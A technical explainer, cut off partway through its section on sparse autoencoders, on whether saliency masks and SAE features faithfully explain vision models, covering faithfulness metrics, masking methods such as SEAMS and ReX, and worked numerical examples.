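# Are Saliency Masks and Sparse Autoencoder Features Faithful Explanations of Vision Models?

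## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, say 0.9 for "strawberry" and 0.02 for "tomato". Engineers adjust millions of internal numbers until the program gives the right answers on labelled training pictures. Because nobody writes down the rule it follows, the finished model comes with no explanation of its answers. A post-hoc explanation tries to supply one afterwards, without changing the model.

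Many vision models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector of numbers. They add one more vector, the CLS token, which collects information about the whole picture as the vectors pass through the model's layers. The vectors at a given layer are the model's activations. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) notes that most classifiers of this kind use only the CLS token in the last step to compute the class scores.

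A sufficiency mask marks a small part of the picture that is enough to keep a chosen output nearly unchanged when other content, called the fill, replaces the rest. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features out of many. People name each feature after the pictures that activate it. A mask that closely outlines a strawberry, or a feature that is active on red fruit, can look right without being true of the model.

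### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility in terms that later work keeps citing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They were writing about language models, but the definitions don't depend on text. They worried that a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but untrue explanation, may be in the worst position of all.

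An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second program that learns from explanations people wrote and then comments on a model's answers. Its comments will sound sensible, but they need not reflect how the model reached those answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about pictures and explain themselves in words. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each picture, measured how much the answer probabilities changed, and checked whether the explanation had mentioned the object. If the explanations tracked what mattered, they would mention an object more often when removing it caused a larger change. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation between mentions and the size of the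 change was between 0.09 and 0.22. Some of that weakness is probably noise, because for the one model that got a control test, passing pictures through the editor without removing anything produced more than half of the average change. Still, explanations often left out an object whose removal had greatly changed the answer probabilities.

Conversely, an explanation can be true of the model but make no sense to anyone. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied three convolutional networks (an older type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They removed pixels from each picture step by step, always choosing those whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until 5% remained. On these remaining pixels, the networks scored 92.5%, 94.8% and 93.3%, within half a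 percentage point of their accuracy on whole pictures. Four people shown such reduced pictures got 19.2% right, where guessing gives 10%. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the networks did about as well as guessing. In a pizza photograph from a larger data set, the pixels that were enough for another network to classify the picture lay mostly on the plate and the table.

That last explanation correctly showed what was enough for that network, though most people who saw it would call it broken. A method that favoured human expectations would have hidden it. The explanation applied only to that network, however. One CIFAR-10 network scored just 25.8% on scraps that the researchers had chosen for another network of the same design.

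The reverse mistake is to assume that sensible-looking explanations are normal for a whole type of model. Schaffer and colleagues applied the final scoring step to every patch, which gives a map of where the evidence for the class seems to lie. They then counted the images in which the object's patches scored higher on average than the background patches. This happened in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16 and 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, though both are common vision transformers that classify accurately.

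Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They called instead for measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

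We can check whether a saliency mask is accurate only after someone has said what its highlighted pixels are supposed to mean. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make this point about highlighted evidence in general in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One person can take a highlight to mean that the prediction depends on those parts of the input, and another can take it to mean that those parts are enough to produce the prediction. Explanations that use features inside the model involve two further claims.

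- This region is enough: the output stays the same when only the region remains.
- This region is needed: the output changes when the region goes.
- The model represents this concept: someone can read the concept off the activations.
- The model uses this concept: the output depends on that part of the activations.

Testing "enough" and "needed" requires only running the model on altered pictures. Testing "represents" requires access to the activations, and testing "uses" requires changing them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the difference between "represents" and "uses" as one between information that is present and information that the model relies on. A small classifier may learn to read "striped" off the activations without error even if the model ignores stripes when it picks a class. Madsen and colleagues raise the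 same doubt about SAEs, which learn to reconstruct the activations of a frozen model. A feature can help with the reconstruction without affecting the model's answer.

Many older saliency maps score each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. As Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a pixel can score high on such a map even when the same information appears elsewhere in the image. A high score therefore doesn't show that the pixel is either sufficient or necessary for the output.

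Even the claim "this region is enough" is incomplete unless it specifies which output the region preserves and what replaces the rest of the picture. The masking method of Trędowicz and colleagues lets the user choose to preserve the class probability, the CLS vector or the patch vectors, and each choice gives a different mask for the same picture. The method fills the rest with a blend of a distorted copy of the picture and a heavily blurred one, so they claim only that the pixels are sufficient "within the optimization composite". The same pixels might not be sufficient if the fill were plain grey.

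### Three formulas and two strawberries

The usual scores for "enough" and "needed" come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models that highlight their evidence. *ERASER* defined the scores for words; for pictures, regions replace words. Here, x is the picture, s(x) is the probability of the class that the model picks on the whole picture, and R is the highlighted region.

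sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure how far the model's predicted probability falls. Sufficiency measures the fall when only the region is kept. A low score is good because it means the region is enough for the prediction. For comprehensiveness, the region is removed instead, and a high score is good because it means the prediction depends on that region.

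Neither formula uses human judgment, and the scores can conflict with it. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of scoring words in film reviews: the model's attention weights, which are part of its own computation, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on altered inputs. Attention agreed better with the evidence that people had marked (0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME, where 1 is perfect), but removing the words that LIME ranked highest had a larger effect on the prediction (comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME and 0.129 for attention).

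Suppose a picture shows two strawberries, and a model gives "strawberry" a probability of 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if neither is.

| Region R | s with only R kept | s with R removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left strawberry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right strawberry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both strawberries | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

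The left strawberry is fully sufficient on its own, but removing it does not change the model's score. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient region will return one strawberry or the other, and the choice between them is arbitrary. If it returns the left one, the mask is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored the right one. A region can also be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a different model gives 0.9 only when both a strawberry and its green leaves are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The leaves then have a comprehensiveness of 0.8, because removing them lowers the score by that much, and a sufficiency of 0.8, because keeping only the leaves lowers it by the same amount.

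Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), is for explanations that give every part of the input a number. Let φ be the list of numbers and I a change to the input, so that x − I is the altered picture. The numbers imply that the score will fall by φ·I, which is each number times the change in its part, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over a chosen spread of changes:

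infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

An infidelity of zero is perfect. Suppose each of the two strawberries gets one number, and I removes one or both. If the test removes one strawberry at a time, the score doesn't change, so the right numbers are 0 and 0. If the test always removes both, the score drops by 0.8, so any pair that adds up to 0.8 is perfect, such as 0.4 and 0.4. If it does all three removals equally often, no pair is perfect, and the best is about 0.27 each, with an infidelity of about 0.07.

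Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on the distribution of changes made to the image, and several well-known methods are each the best for some distribution. The gradient is best for tiny changes to single pixels, and occlusion scores are best for blanking one pixel at a time. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, are best for blanking random groups of pixels with a particular weighting. Infidelity therefore cannot be used to choose among these methods until someone has decided which changes matter.

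### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues break every such criterion into three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original. The assessment is what counts as a good response from the model at each comparison. The aggregation is how the tester combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form. For infidelity and one related criterion, the explanation's numbers should predict or track the changes in score. For comprehensiveness and related criteria, altering the highlighted parts should change the score. For sufficiency and related criteria, the highlighted parts alone should be enough to maintain the score, or altering everything else should leave the score unchanged.

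They also constructed a small example in which the three formulas above contradict one another. An input has four parts, and the model's score is 20 when all are present. Removing only part 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, respectively. They compare three explanations. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the highlighted region is the two parts with the highest numbers in each explanation.

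| Numbers for parts 1 to 4 | Highlighted pair | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one criterion. The one in the top row is exactly right on every single removal but ranks last on the other two criteria. The results contain no noise or measurement error, so better measurement would not help. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because it sets the model's behaviour as the standard but doesn't specify what about that behaviour the explanation must get right, which has to be determined by how the explanation will be used.

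For masks, the right test of faithfulness seems to depend on the question being asked. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the rulers dermatologists lay beside suspicious spots. An auditor who wants to know whether a ruler alone can trigger the diagnosis needs a test of whether the ruler is enough, while a doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient's diagnosis would stay the same without the ruler needs a test of whether it is needed. The two tests may give different answers without either being wrong.

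*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which compares heatmap methods for a detector of AI-made pictures, makes its choice explicit. It treats a heatmap as a claim about causes and states the acceptance rule before the results. Deleting what the map highlights must change the detector's score more than deleting what the best of three trivial maps highlights (random noise, a blob in the centre, or the picture's edges), and the confidence interval for the margin must stay above zero. This is a strict test of whether the highlighted region is needed. A map that highlights only one of two strawberries would fail this test but would still be a flawless sufficiency mask.

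The three-part account covers only inputs and scores, which limits its use for SAEs. Two models could give identical scores on every altered picture while one detects whole strawberries and the other adds up evidence from red patches and seeds. Any mask would be equally true of both models, but a feature named "strawberry" might be true of only one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness implicitly assume this cannot happen, that is, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption matters little for masks but is crucial for claims that a model uses a concept, so those claims need evidence from inside the model.

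### Interventions the model was trained to handle

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, which develops language models with built-in explanations, propose a stricter definition. It requires specifying a set of interventions, such as removing a piece of the input or turning a concept up or down, and a tolerance. An explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means the effects it predicts match the actual effects within the tolerance. Validity means the model's training included such interventions or explicitly prepared the model for them.

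The validity condition is needed because an image with a large grey hole is out of distribution, unlike anything in ordinary training data. The model's response to it may reflect how the model handles holes rather than what the missing part contributed to its output. Guide Labs addresses this by training with parts of the input missing, so that such inputs are no longer out of distribution.

Agreement is close to infidelity with a passing threshold, and it fits within the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues. Validity is different because it concerns the model's training, which no collection of scores can reveal. Applying it to the CIFAR-10 result would mean rejecting that result, because the networks were trained on whole pictures, and a picture with 95% of its pixels blanked is nothing like a whole one. Rejecting it goes too far, since the networks did give those answers, and the claim that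 the remaining pixels were enough, with that fill, still stands. But validity does cast doubt on using those answers to infer how a network handles the whole picture.

Carter and colleagues partly address the objection that small subsets of an image's pixels are unfamiliar inputs. They trained new networks only on such subsets, and these networks reached between 92% and 95% accuracy on subsets of unseen images. The subsets therefore carry a real signal. But the new networks are not the ones that needed explaining. Also, an earlier network's confidence in its own answer guided the choice of pixels, so the choice itself may have revealed part of the answer.

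Requiring validity would rule out most mask tests on classifiers trained only on whole pictures, however well the masks predicted the outputs. SAE features could do somewhat better, because Madsen and colleagues accept changes to a concept inside the model that stay within the range of values observed for it. An SAE feature is inactive on most inputs, so setting it to zero gives it a value it often has, although its absence may be new in combination with everything else in that picture.

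## How sufficiency masks are computed

Older saliency maps use the gradient of the class score, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the score. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) shows a problem with this using a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, so every image gets the same map, whether it shows a robin or an empty sky. The gradients of deep networks do vary with the image, but they were still strong in areas with no obvious information. A sufficiency mask instead comes from making large changes to thousands of pixels at once.

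### From deletion to preservation

Fong and Vedaldi described two searches. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, and their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. In both, every pixel has a mask value between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep). Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks, improves these values while the classifier itself stays fixed. In the preservation game, the search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

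λ × (sum of the mask values) − s(x with only the mask kept)

The number λ sets the penalty for each pixel included in the mask. A high λ makes the mask smaller but lowers the score somewhat.

This kind of search can lower the class score by creating artefacts instead of deleting the object. In one picture, the mask was supposed to delete a pole, but it created sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, which were enough to lower the score. Fong and Vedaldi made such artefacts less likely by computing a coarse mask and enlarging it, penalising ragged edges, and shifting the mask slightly at random during the search. They also preferred blur as a fill, since flat colour and noise create sharp contrasts more easily. With these precautions, the deletion game unexpectedly placed the mask for the class "chocolate sauce" on a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar of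 sauce. The training pictures for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, called the two targets the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. In a picture of several seals, the smallest sufficient region was part of one seal's face, with whiskers, which kept the classifier's confidence above 90%. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal. They also warned that no fill is neutral. A flat green fill, for example, might suggest grass and raise the probability of "giraffe". Their method combined both targets and trained a second network to draw the mask in one pass, with a randomly chosen fill each time.

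Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, later found that combining the two targets gave the best masks. But they chose between methods mainly by how well the masks matched boxes that people had drawn around objects, which measures plausibility. A mask that marks every seal will score well even if the classifier doesn't need all of them.

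Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replaced the soft mask with a yes-or-no choice for each pixel. Their method finds what they call sufficient input subsets:

1. Choose a threshold that the score must reach, such as 0.9.
2. Replace pixels with their average value one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss lowers the score least, until none are left.
3. Put pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches the threshold. These pixels are the first subset.
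4. Blank out that subset and repeat the search on the rest of the picture, until what remains can no longer reach the threshold.

No pixel in a subset is redundant, because removing any one of them lowers the score below the threshold. Blanking out all the subsets together also lowers it below the threshold. This kind of step-by-step removal produced the 5% subsets in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. It is slow on large images because each removal requires testing all the remaining pixels.

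Nobody knows what λ should be for soft masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so masks made with different weightings are hard to compare. They fixed the area instead. Their method finds the best smooth mask covering 5% of the picture, then 10%, 20% and so on, and reports the smallest area that reaches the original score. This implies that no smaller mask would have been enough, but only among smooth masks of the areas tried, and only if gradient descent found the best mask at each size.

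### SEAMS step by step

SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues presented in July 2026, returns to a size penalty but changes how the mask and the fill work. The user chooses which output to preserve (a class probability, the CLS vector or the patch vectors), and SEAMS computes that output on the original image and keeps it as a fixed target.

Each pixel then gets an adjustable number ℓ, which can be positive or negative. Three operations turn these numbers into a mask M:

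u = ln(1 + e^ℓ)

v = α × u ÷ (average of u over all pixels)

M = v, or 1 if v is larger than 1

The first operation, softplus, makes every number positive. The second rescales the numbers so that their average is α, the budget, and the third reduces any number above 1 to 1. The search also adjusts the budget, and so determines the size of the mask. Here is the calculation for a four-pixel picture with a budget of 0.5.

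| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable number ℓ | 6 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| After softplus (u) | 6.00 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| After rescaling to an average of 0.5 (v) | 1.56 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| After clipping (M) | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Pixel 1 is now fully visible and pixel 4 almost fully replaced. Because the pixels share one budget, raising one pixel's number can lower the mask values of the others, even if their own numbers don't change. If the first number rises from 6 to 10, pixel 1 stays at 1.00, but pixel 2 falls from 0.34 to 0.22 and pixel 3 from 0.08 to 0.05. This effect pushes most mask values towards 0 or 1, while other recent methods need an extra penalty to do so. *Med-CAM* (2026), a masking method for medical images, penalises the sum of |m − m²| over all mask values m, which is zero only when every value is exactly 0 or 1. Because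 of clipping, the budget is an upper limit on the visible share. With the original numbers, the average of M is 0.36, well below the budget of 0.5.

SEAMS then builds a composite picture from the original, a distorted copy and a blurred copy. The distorted copy is made by heavily altering the original, including rotating it by any angle, swirling it, shifting its colours and pasting grey rectangles over parts of it. At each pixel, the original has weight M, the distorted copy has the smaller of α and 1 − M, and the blurred copy makes up the rest. Pixel 2 above would be 34% original, 50% distorted and 16% blurred.

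The distorted copy is meant to stop the search from relying on colours and textures that remain visible through the blur, but its share shrinks with the budget. At a budget of 0.017, a typical final value for a class probability, a fully replaced pixel is 1.7% distorted copy and 98.3% blur. The sufficiency of such a small mask is therefore tested almost entirely against a blurred version of the same picture, which still contains the rough layout and colours. The scores fall when the replaced pixels are plain grey instead.

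Before the model sees the composite, SEAMS randomly crops, rotates, flips and slightly recolours it. The target stays as it was, so the mask has to work under these changes too. The search minimises this loss:

loss = average of ‖output on the altered composite − target‖² + 2α

For a class probability, cutting the budget by one percentage point lowers the objective by 0.02. An error of 0.14 in the probability raises it by about the same amount, because 0.14² is roughly 0.02. The search can therefore return a smaller mask that noticeably changes the output, so "preserved" means approximately preserved. The weight of 2 is also the same for all targets, even though one probability and a vector of several hundred numbers are on different scales. Fong and colleagues had tried to remove this problem by fixing the area.

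The search begins with every ℓ at zero and a budget of 0.25, which makes the mask a uniform 0.25. Each step draws four new distorted copies and four new blurs, builds four composites, averages the loss and adjusts the pixel numbers and the budget slightly. The model's weights never change. The mask after 2,000 steps is the explanation. Those steps take about 40 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card.

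### How small the masks are and what they preserve

Trędowicz and colleagues report the final budget, averaged over ten pictures, for each of four models. Two are vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. The other two are ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional networks without a CLS token, so the vector that summarises the whole picture takes its place.

| Output to preserve | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Base |
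|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| CLS or summary vector | 8.6% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Patch vectors | 6.3% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 8.5% |

At the standard size of 224 by 224 pixels, 1.7% is about 850 pixels, or a square 29 pixels wide. Ten pictures is a small sample, but the difference in mask size between class probabilities and the transformers' CLS vectors is large. It makes sense that preserving a single probability takes less of the picture than preserving a vector that also carries information about the rest of the picture.

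Mask sizes in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the masks don't preserve their targets equally well. For ViT-S/16, the mask for the patch vectors is smaller than the mask for the CLS vector, partly because it preserves its target less well. The patch vectors on the blur-filled picture had a similarity of 0.69 to the originals, compared with 0.92 for the CLS vector (1 would be a perfect match).

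The choice of which output to preserve can change the mask considerably. For a photograph of an ice cream sundae with chocolate drizzle, ViT-S/16 gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. When Trędowicz and colleagues preserved the CLS vector, the mask covered both the scoop and the drizzle, with a budget of 10.5%. For "ice cream", the budget fell to 1.6% and the mask concentrated on the white scoop. For "chocolate sauce", the budget was 1.4% and the mask moved to the brown drizzle.

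The second mask looks more sensible than the spoon that Fong and Vedaldi found for the same class, but it doesn't contradict their result. They used a different network and picture, and they looked for what to delete. A drizzle can be enough for "chocolate sauce" even if a spoon would also raise the score.

### What a mask guarantees about the removed pixels

Definitions of a sufficient mask differ in what may replace the rest of the image. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the existing definitions into three forms, all of which require the model's top class to stay the same when the rest is replaced.

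| Form | What replaces the removed pixels | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed fill, such as grey | The class stays the same with that fill |
| Probabilistic | Random fills from a chosen distribution | The class stays the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95% |
| Robust | Every possible fill within a chosen range | The class never changes within that range |

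Suppose a mask keeps one strawberry, and the model still predicts "strawberry" when the rest of the image is grey. The mask is then sufficient in the baseline sense. Now suppose random photographs fill the rest, and in 3 out of 100 cases the photograph contains a large tomato and the prediction changes. The mask is sufficient in the probabilistic sense if the user allows 5% failures, but not if the user allows only 1%. It is not sufficient in the robust sense if the range includes all photographs, because robust sufficiency allows no failures within the range.

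Whether robust sufficiency is the strongest of the three depends on the range of fills it covers. Checking every possible fill is usually impractical, so many methods allow only small changes to the original pixel values. A second strawberry would then remain clearly visible in every test. Passing such a test shows that small changes outside the mask can't change the model's answer, which is useful in safety-critical systems, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if the second strawberry were gone.

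SEAMS is closest to the probabilistic form because it uses random distortions, but it doesn't fully match any of the three. All its fills come from the same picture, and users can't tell from a low average error how often the class would change.

A model can also be built to produce its own mask, although the mask is then no longer a post-hoc explanation. Bassan and colleagues train a classifier to output a sufficient region along with its answer, so it sees partly replaced pictures during training. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), the model generates the mask first and then classifies only the masked picture. We therefore know what information the classifier had, but the paper concedes that it is hard to tell whether the excluded regions held anything useful.

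### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

A separate line of work starts from the philosophical theory of causation in which one finds an event's causes by asking what would have happened otherwise. It treats each pixel as either on, with its original value, or off, with a baseline value. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal sufficient pixel set as one that keeps the top class when all other pixels are off and contains no smaller set that does the same. This is a baseline guarantee, because it covers only the case where the other pixels take their baseline values. A minimal set may not be the smallest sufficient set in the image.

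*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes ReX, the usual tool for finding these sets. ReX divides the picture into four parts, blanks out every combination of them and runs the model on each result. It gives more credit to parts that are often visible when the class stays the same, then divides those parts further and repeats the test. After 20 rounds with different random divisions, it ranks the pixels by credit and adds them to a blank picture in that order until the model returns the original class. The resulting set is approximately minimal, because finding an exactly minimal one is intractable.

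The credit approximates what Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) call the degree of responsibility in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*. A pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set of pixels that includes that pixel and counts as a cause of the classification. If we treat each strawberry in the two-strawberry picture as a single unit, both have to be hidden before the class changes, so each has a responsibility of 1/2, whereas a sufficiency mask could give one of them 1 and the other 0.

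A minimal sufficient pixel set is guaranteed to preserve the network's top class, but not its confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) includes an image of a washbasin that a network classified correctly with a confidence of 0.6. Given only the sufficient pixels, the network still ranked "washbasin" first, but with a confidence of 0.04. Under SEAMS, that drop would be a large error, because the method is meant to preserve the probability itself.

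Adding pixels to a sufficient set can also make it insufficient. In one picture of a ladybug, a small set of pixels was enough for the model to answer "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the picture changed the answer to "newt". Given the whole picture, the model again answered "ladybug". Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stricter version of sufficiency, in which the class must stay the same under a collection of fills. If the collection includes every possible fill, this is the same as robust sufficiency with no limit on the range.

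They also measured how much more of the picture the stricter requirements take. Across three networks, ReX needed about 4% of the picture on average to keep the class, but about 53% for a set that was both sufficient and necessary and matched the original confidence to four decimal places. SEAMS needs 1 to 2% for a class probability, but it accepts an approximate match and leaves a blurred copy of the picture in place, so its figures aren't directly comparable with ReX's.

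Set sizes also vary a lot between models. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 classifiers and found that the average set ranged from 5% of the picture for a large ConvNeXt model to 25% for an Inception model, an older convolutional design. Nearly all the test pictures were out of distribution, and the paper notes that set size seems to indicate how well a model copes with blanked-out pictures. A model may need a large set simply because it handles blank areas badly, so a small set is not clear evidence that a model concentrates on a few details.

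### Why a mask picks one strawberry out of several

Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS on fourteen pictures with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. The masks concentrated on one or a few of the objects, while DAVE, a gradient-based method, highlighted all of them.

This happens because the loss penalizes larger masks. Suppose each strawberry in the earlier two-strawberry example takes up 1% of the picture. A mask over one strawberry and a mask over both have no error, but the penalty is 0.02 for one and 0.04 for both. Keeping the second strawberry therefore only raises the loss. Which one the search keeps may depend on small differences in size or sharpness, or on the random distortions.

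The result would change if the model needed both. Carter and colleagues worked out both cases for their method. If the score is the highest of several separate pieces of evidence, so that any one is enough, the method returns each piece as its own subset. If the score is the lowest of them, so that all must be present, it returns one subset containing every piece. Seeing this difference requires the repeated search, because a single SEAMS run on the strawberries stops after finding one of the alternatives.

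Images commonly have more than one sufficient region. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found about two per image when the regions could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. The regions can also show different objects. Chockler and colleagues found three small sufficient regions in a photograph that a network classified as "tennis racket". Two included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third was part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A user who saw only one of the racket masks would not know that the shorts were also sufficient for the classification.

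Masks that must preserve more than the class can include objects that class-only masks leave out. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, search for masks that preserve both the class and the activations at five layers of the network. On a picture with several otters, their explanations highlighted each one, probably because removing an otter changes the activations at its position even when the class stays the same. By the same reasoning, a SEAMS mask for the patch vectors should be more likely to cover both strawberries than a mask for the class probability.

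A user who sees a mask on the left strawberry may conclude that this strawberry was enough to keep the chosen output approximately the same, given the fill the method used. The user may also conclude that the sharp detail of the right strawberry wasn't needed as long as the left one was there. The mask doesn't show that the model ignored the right strawberry or needed the left one.

This matters most when someone is checking whether a model relies on a cue it shouldn't. If a mask for the skin cancer classifier mentioned earlier included only the suspicious spot, the ruler beside it might still be enough on its own to produce the diagnosis. To find out, the auditor would have to blank out the spot and search again, or test the ruler directly.

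## How sparse autoencoder features become explanations

A sufficiency mask shows which part of a picture is enough to produce an output, but not which property of that part matters. A mask over a strawberry could be sufficient because of the fruit's colour, its seeds or its outline. An explanation based on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features lists such properties and the strength of each. It relies on two ideas about how models store information in their activations.

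### Directions and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along the "striped" direction, for example, the more strongly the model represents stripes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, popularised this hypothesis. It also introduced superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

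*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a single number stores two concepts. Suppose the number is +1 when a picture contains stripes, −1 when it contains wheels, and 0 when it contains neither. Reading positive values as stripes and negative values as wheels fails only for pictures with both, such as a striped car, because +1 and −1 cancel out. If each concept independently appears in 1% of pictures, both appear in one picture in 10,000, and this readout still captures about 99% of the variation in each concept. A linear readout can't treat positive and negative values differently, so it captures only half of the variation, however rare the concepts are. This is why an SAE needs a non-linear step to separate overlapping concepts.

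The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, in which some are. The weak version is very hard to refute, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples to the strong one. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, appears to represent handwritten digits by how close an activation is to certain central points.

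An SAE returns a dictionary of directions whether or not the model's concepts are directions, so finding one doesn't confirm the linear representation hypothesis. A dictionary can also have all the expected mathematical properties without making sense to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list three such properties: more features than dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions, and few active features at a time. They argue that these are at most necessary for finding concepts that people can understand.

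### Encoding and decoding one activation

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard design:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The activation is x, z holds the strength of every feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The encoder E computes one number per feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's direction, so decoding multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results. The vectors b and c are adjustable offsets. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, scaled by λ.

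In a small example, the activation has two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features. Here b is zero and every offset in c is −0.2.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Before ReLU | Strength | Direction | Strength × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −1 | −1.2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Leafy | −2, 1 | −2.2 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Red and leafy | 0.6, 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.88, 3.84) |

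The SAE rebuilds the activation (3, 4) as (2.88, 3.84), an error of (0.12, 0.16). It could have rebuilt the activation exactly in two ways, but both have a higher loss when λ is 0.4.

| Active features | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and leafy at 4.8 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| Red and leafy at 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Red at 3, leafy at 4 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The penalty makes the activation strength slightly too low, a problem known as activation shrinkage. It also leaves the "red" feature inactive on something red, because using the combined feature incurs a smaller penalty. Researchers call this absorption. A user who searched for red things by looking at the "red" feature would miss this one.

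### Other ways to limit or stabilise the features

TopK SAEs drop the penalty that shrinks feature strengths. Instead, they keep the k features with the highest values and set the rest to zero. The drawback is that a plain patch of sky gets the same number of features as a crowded street.

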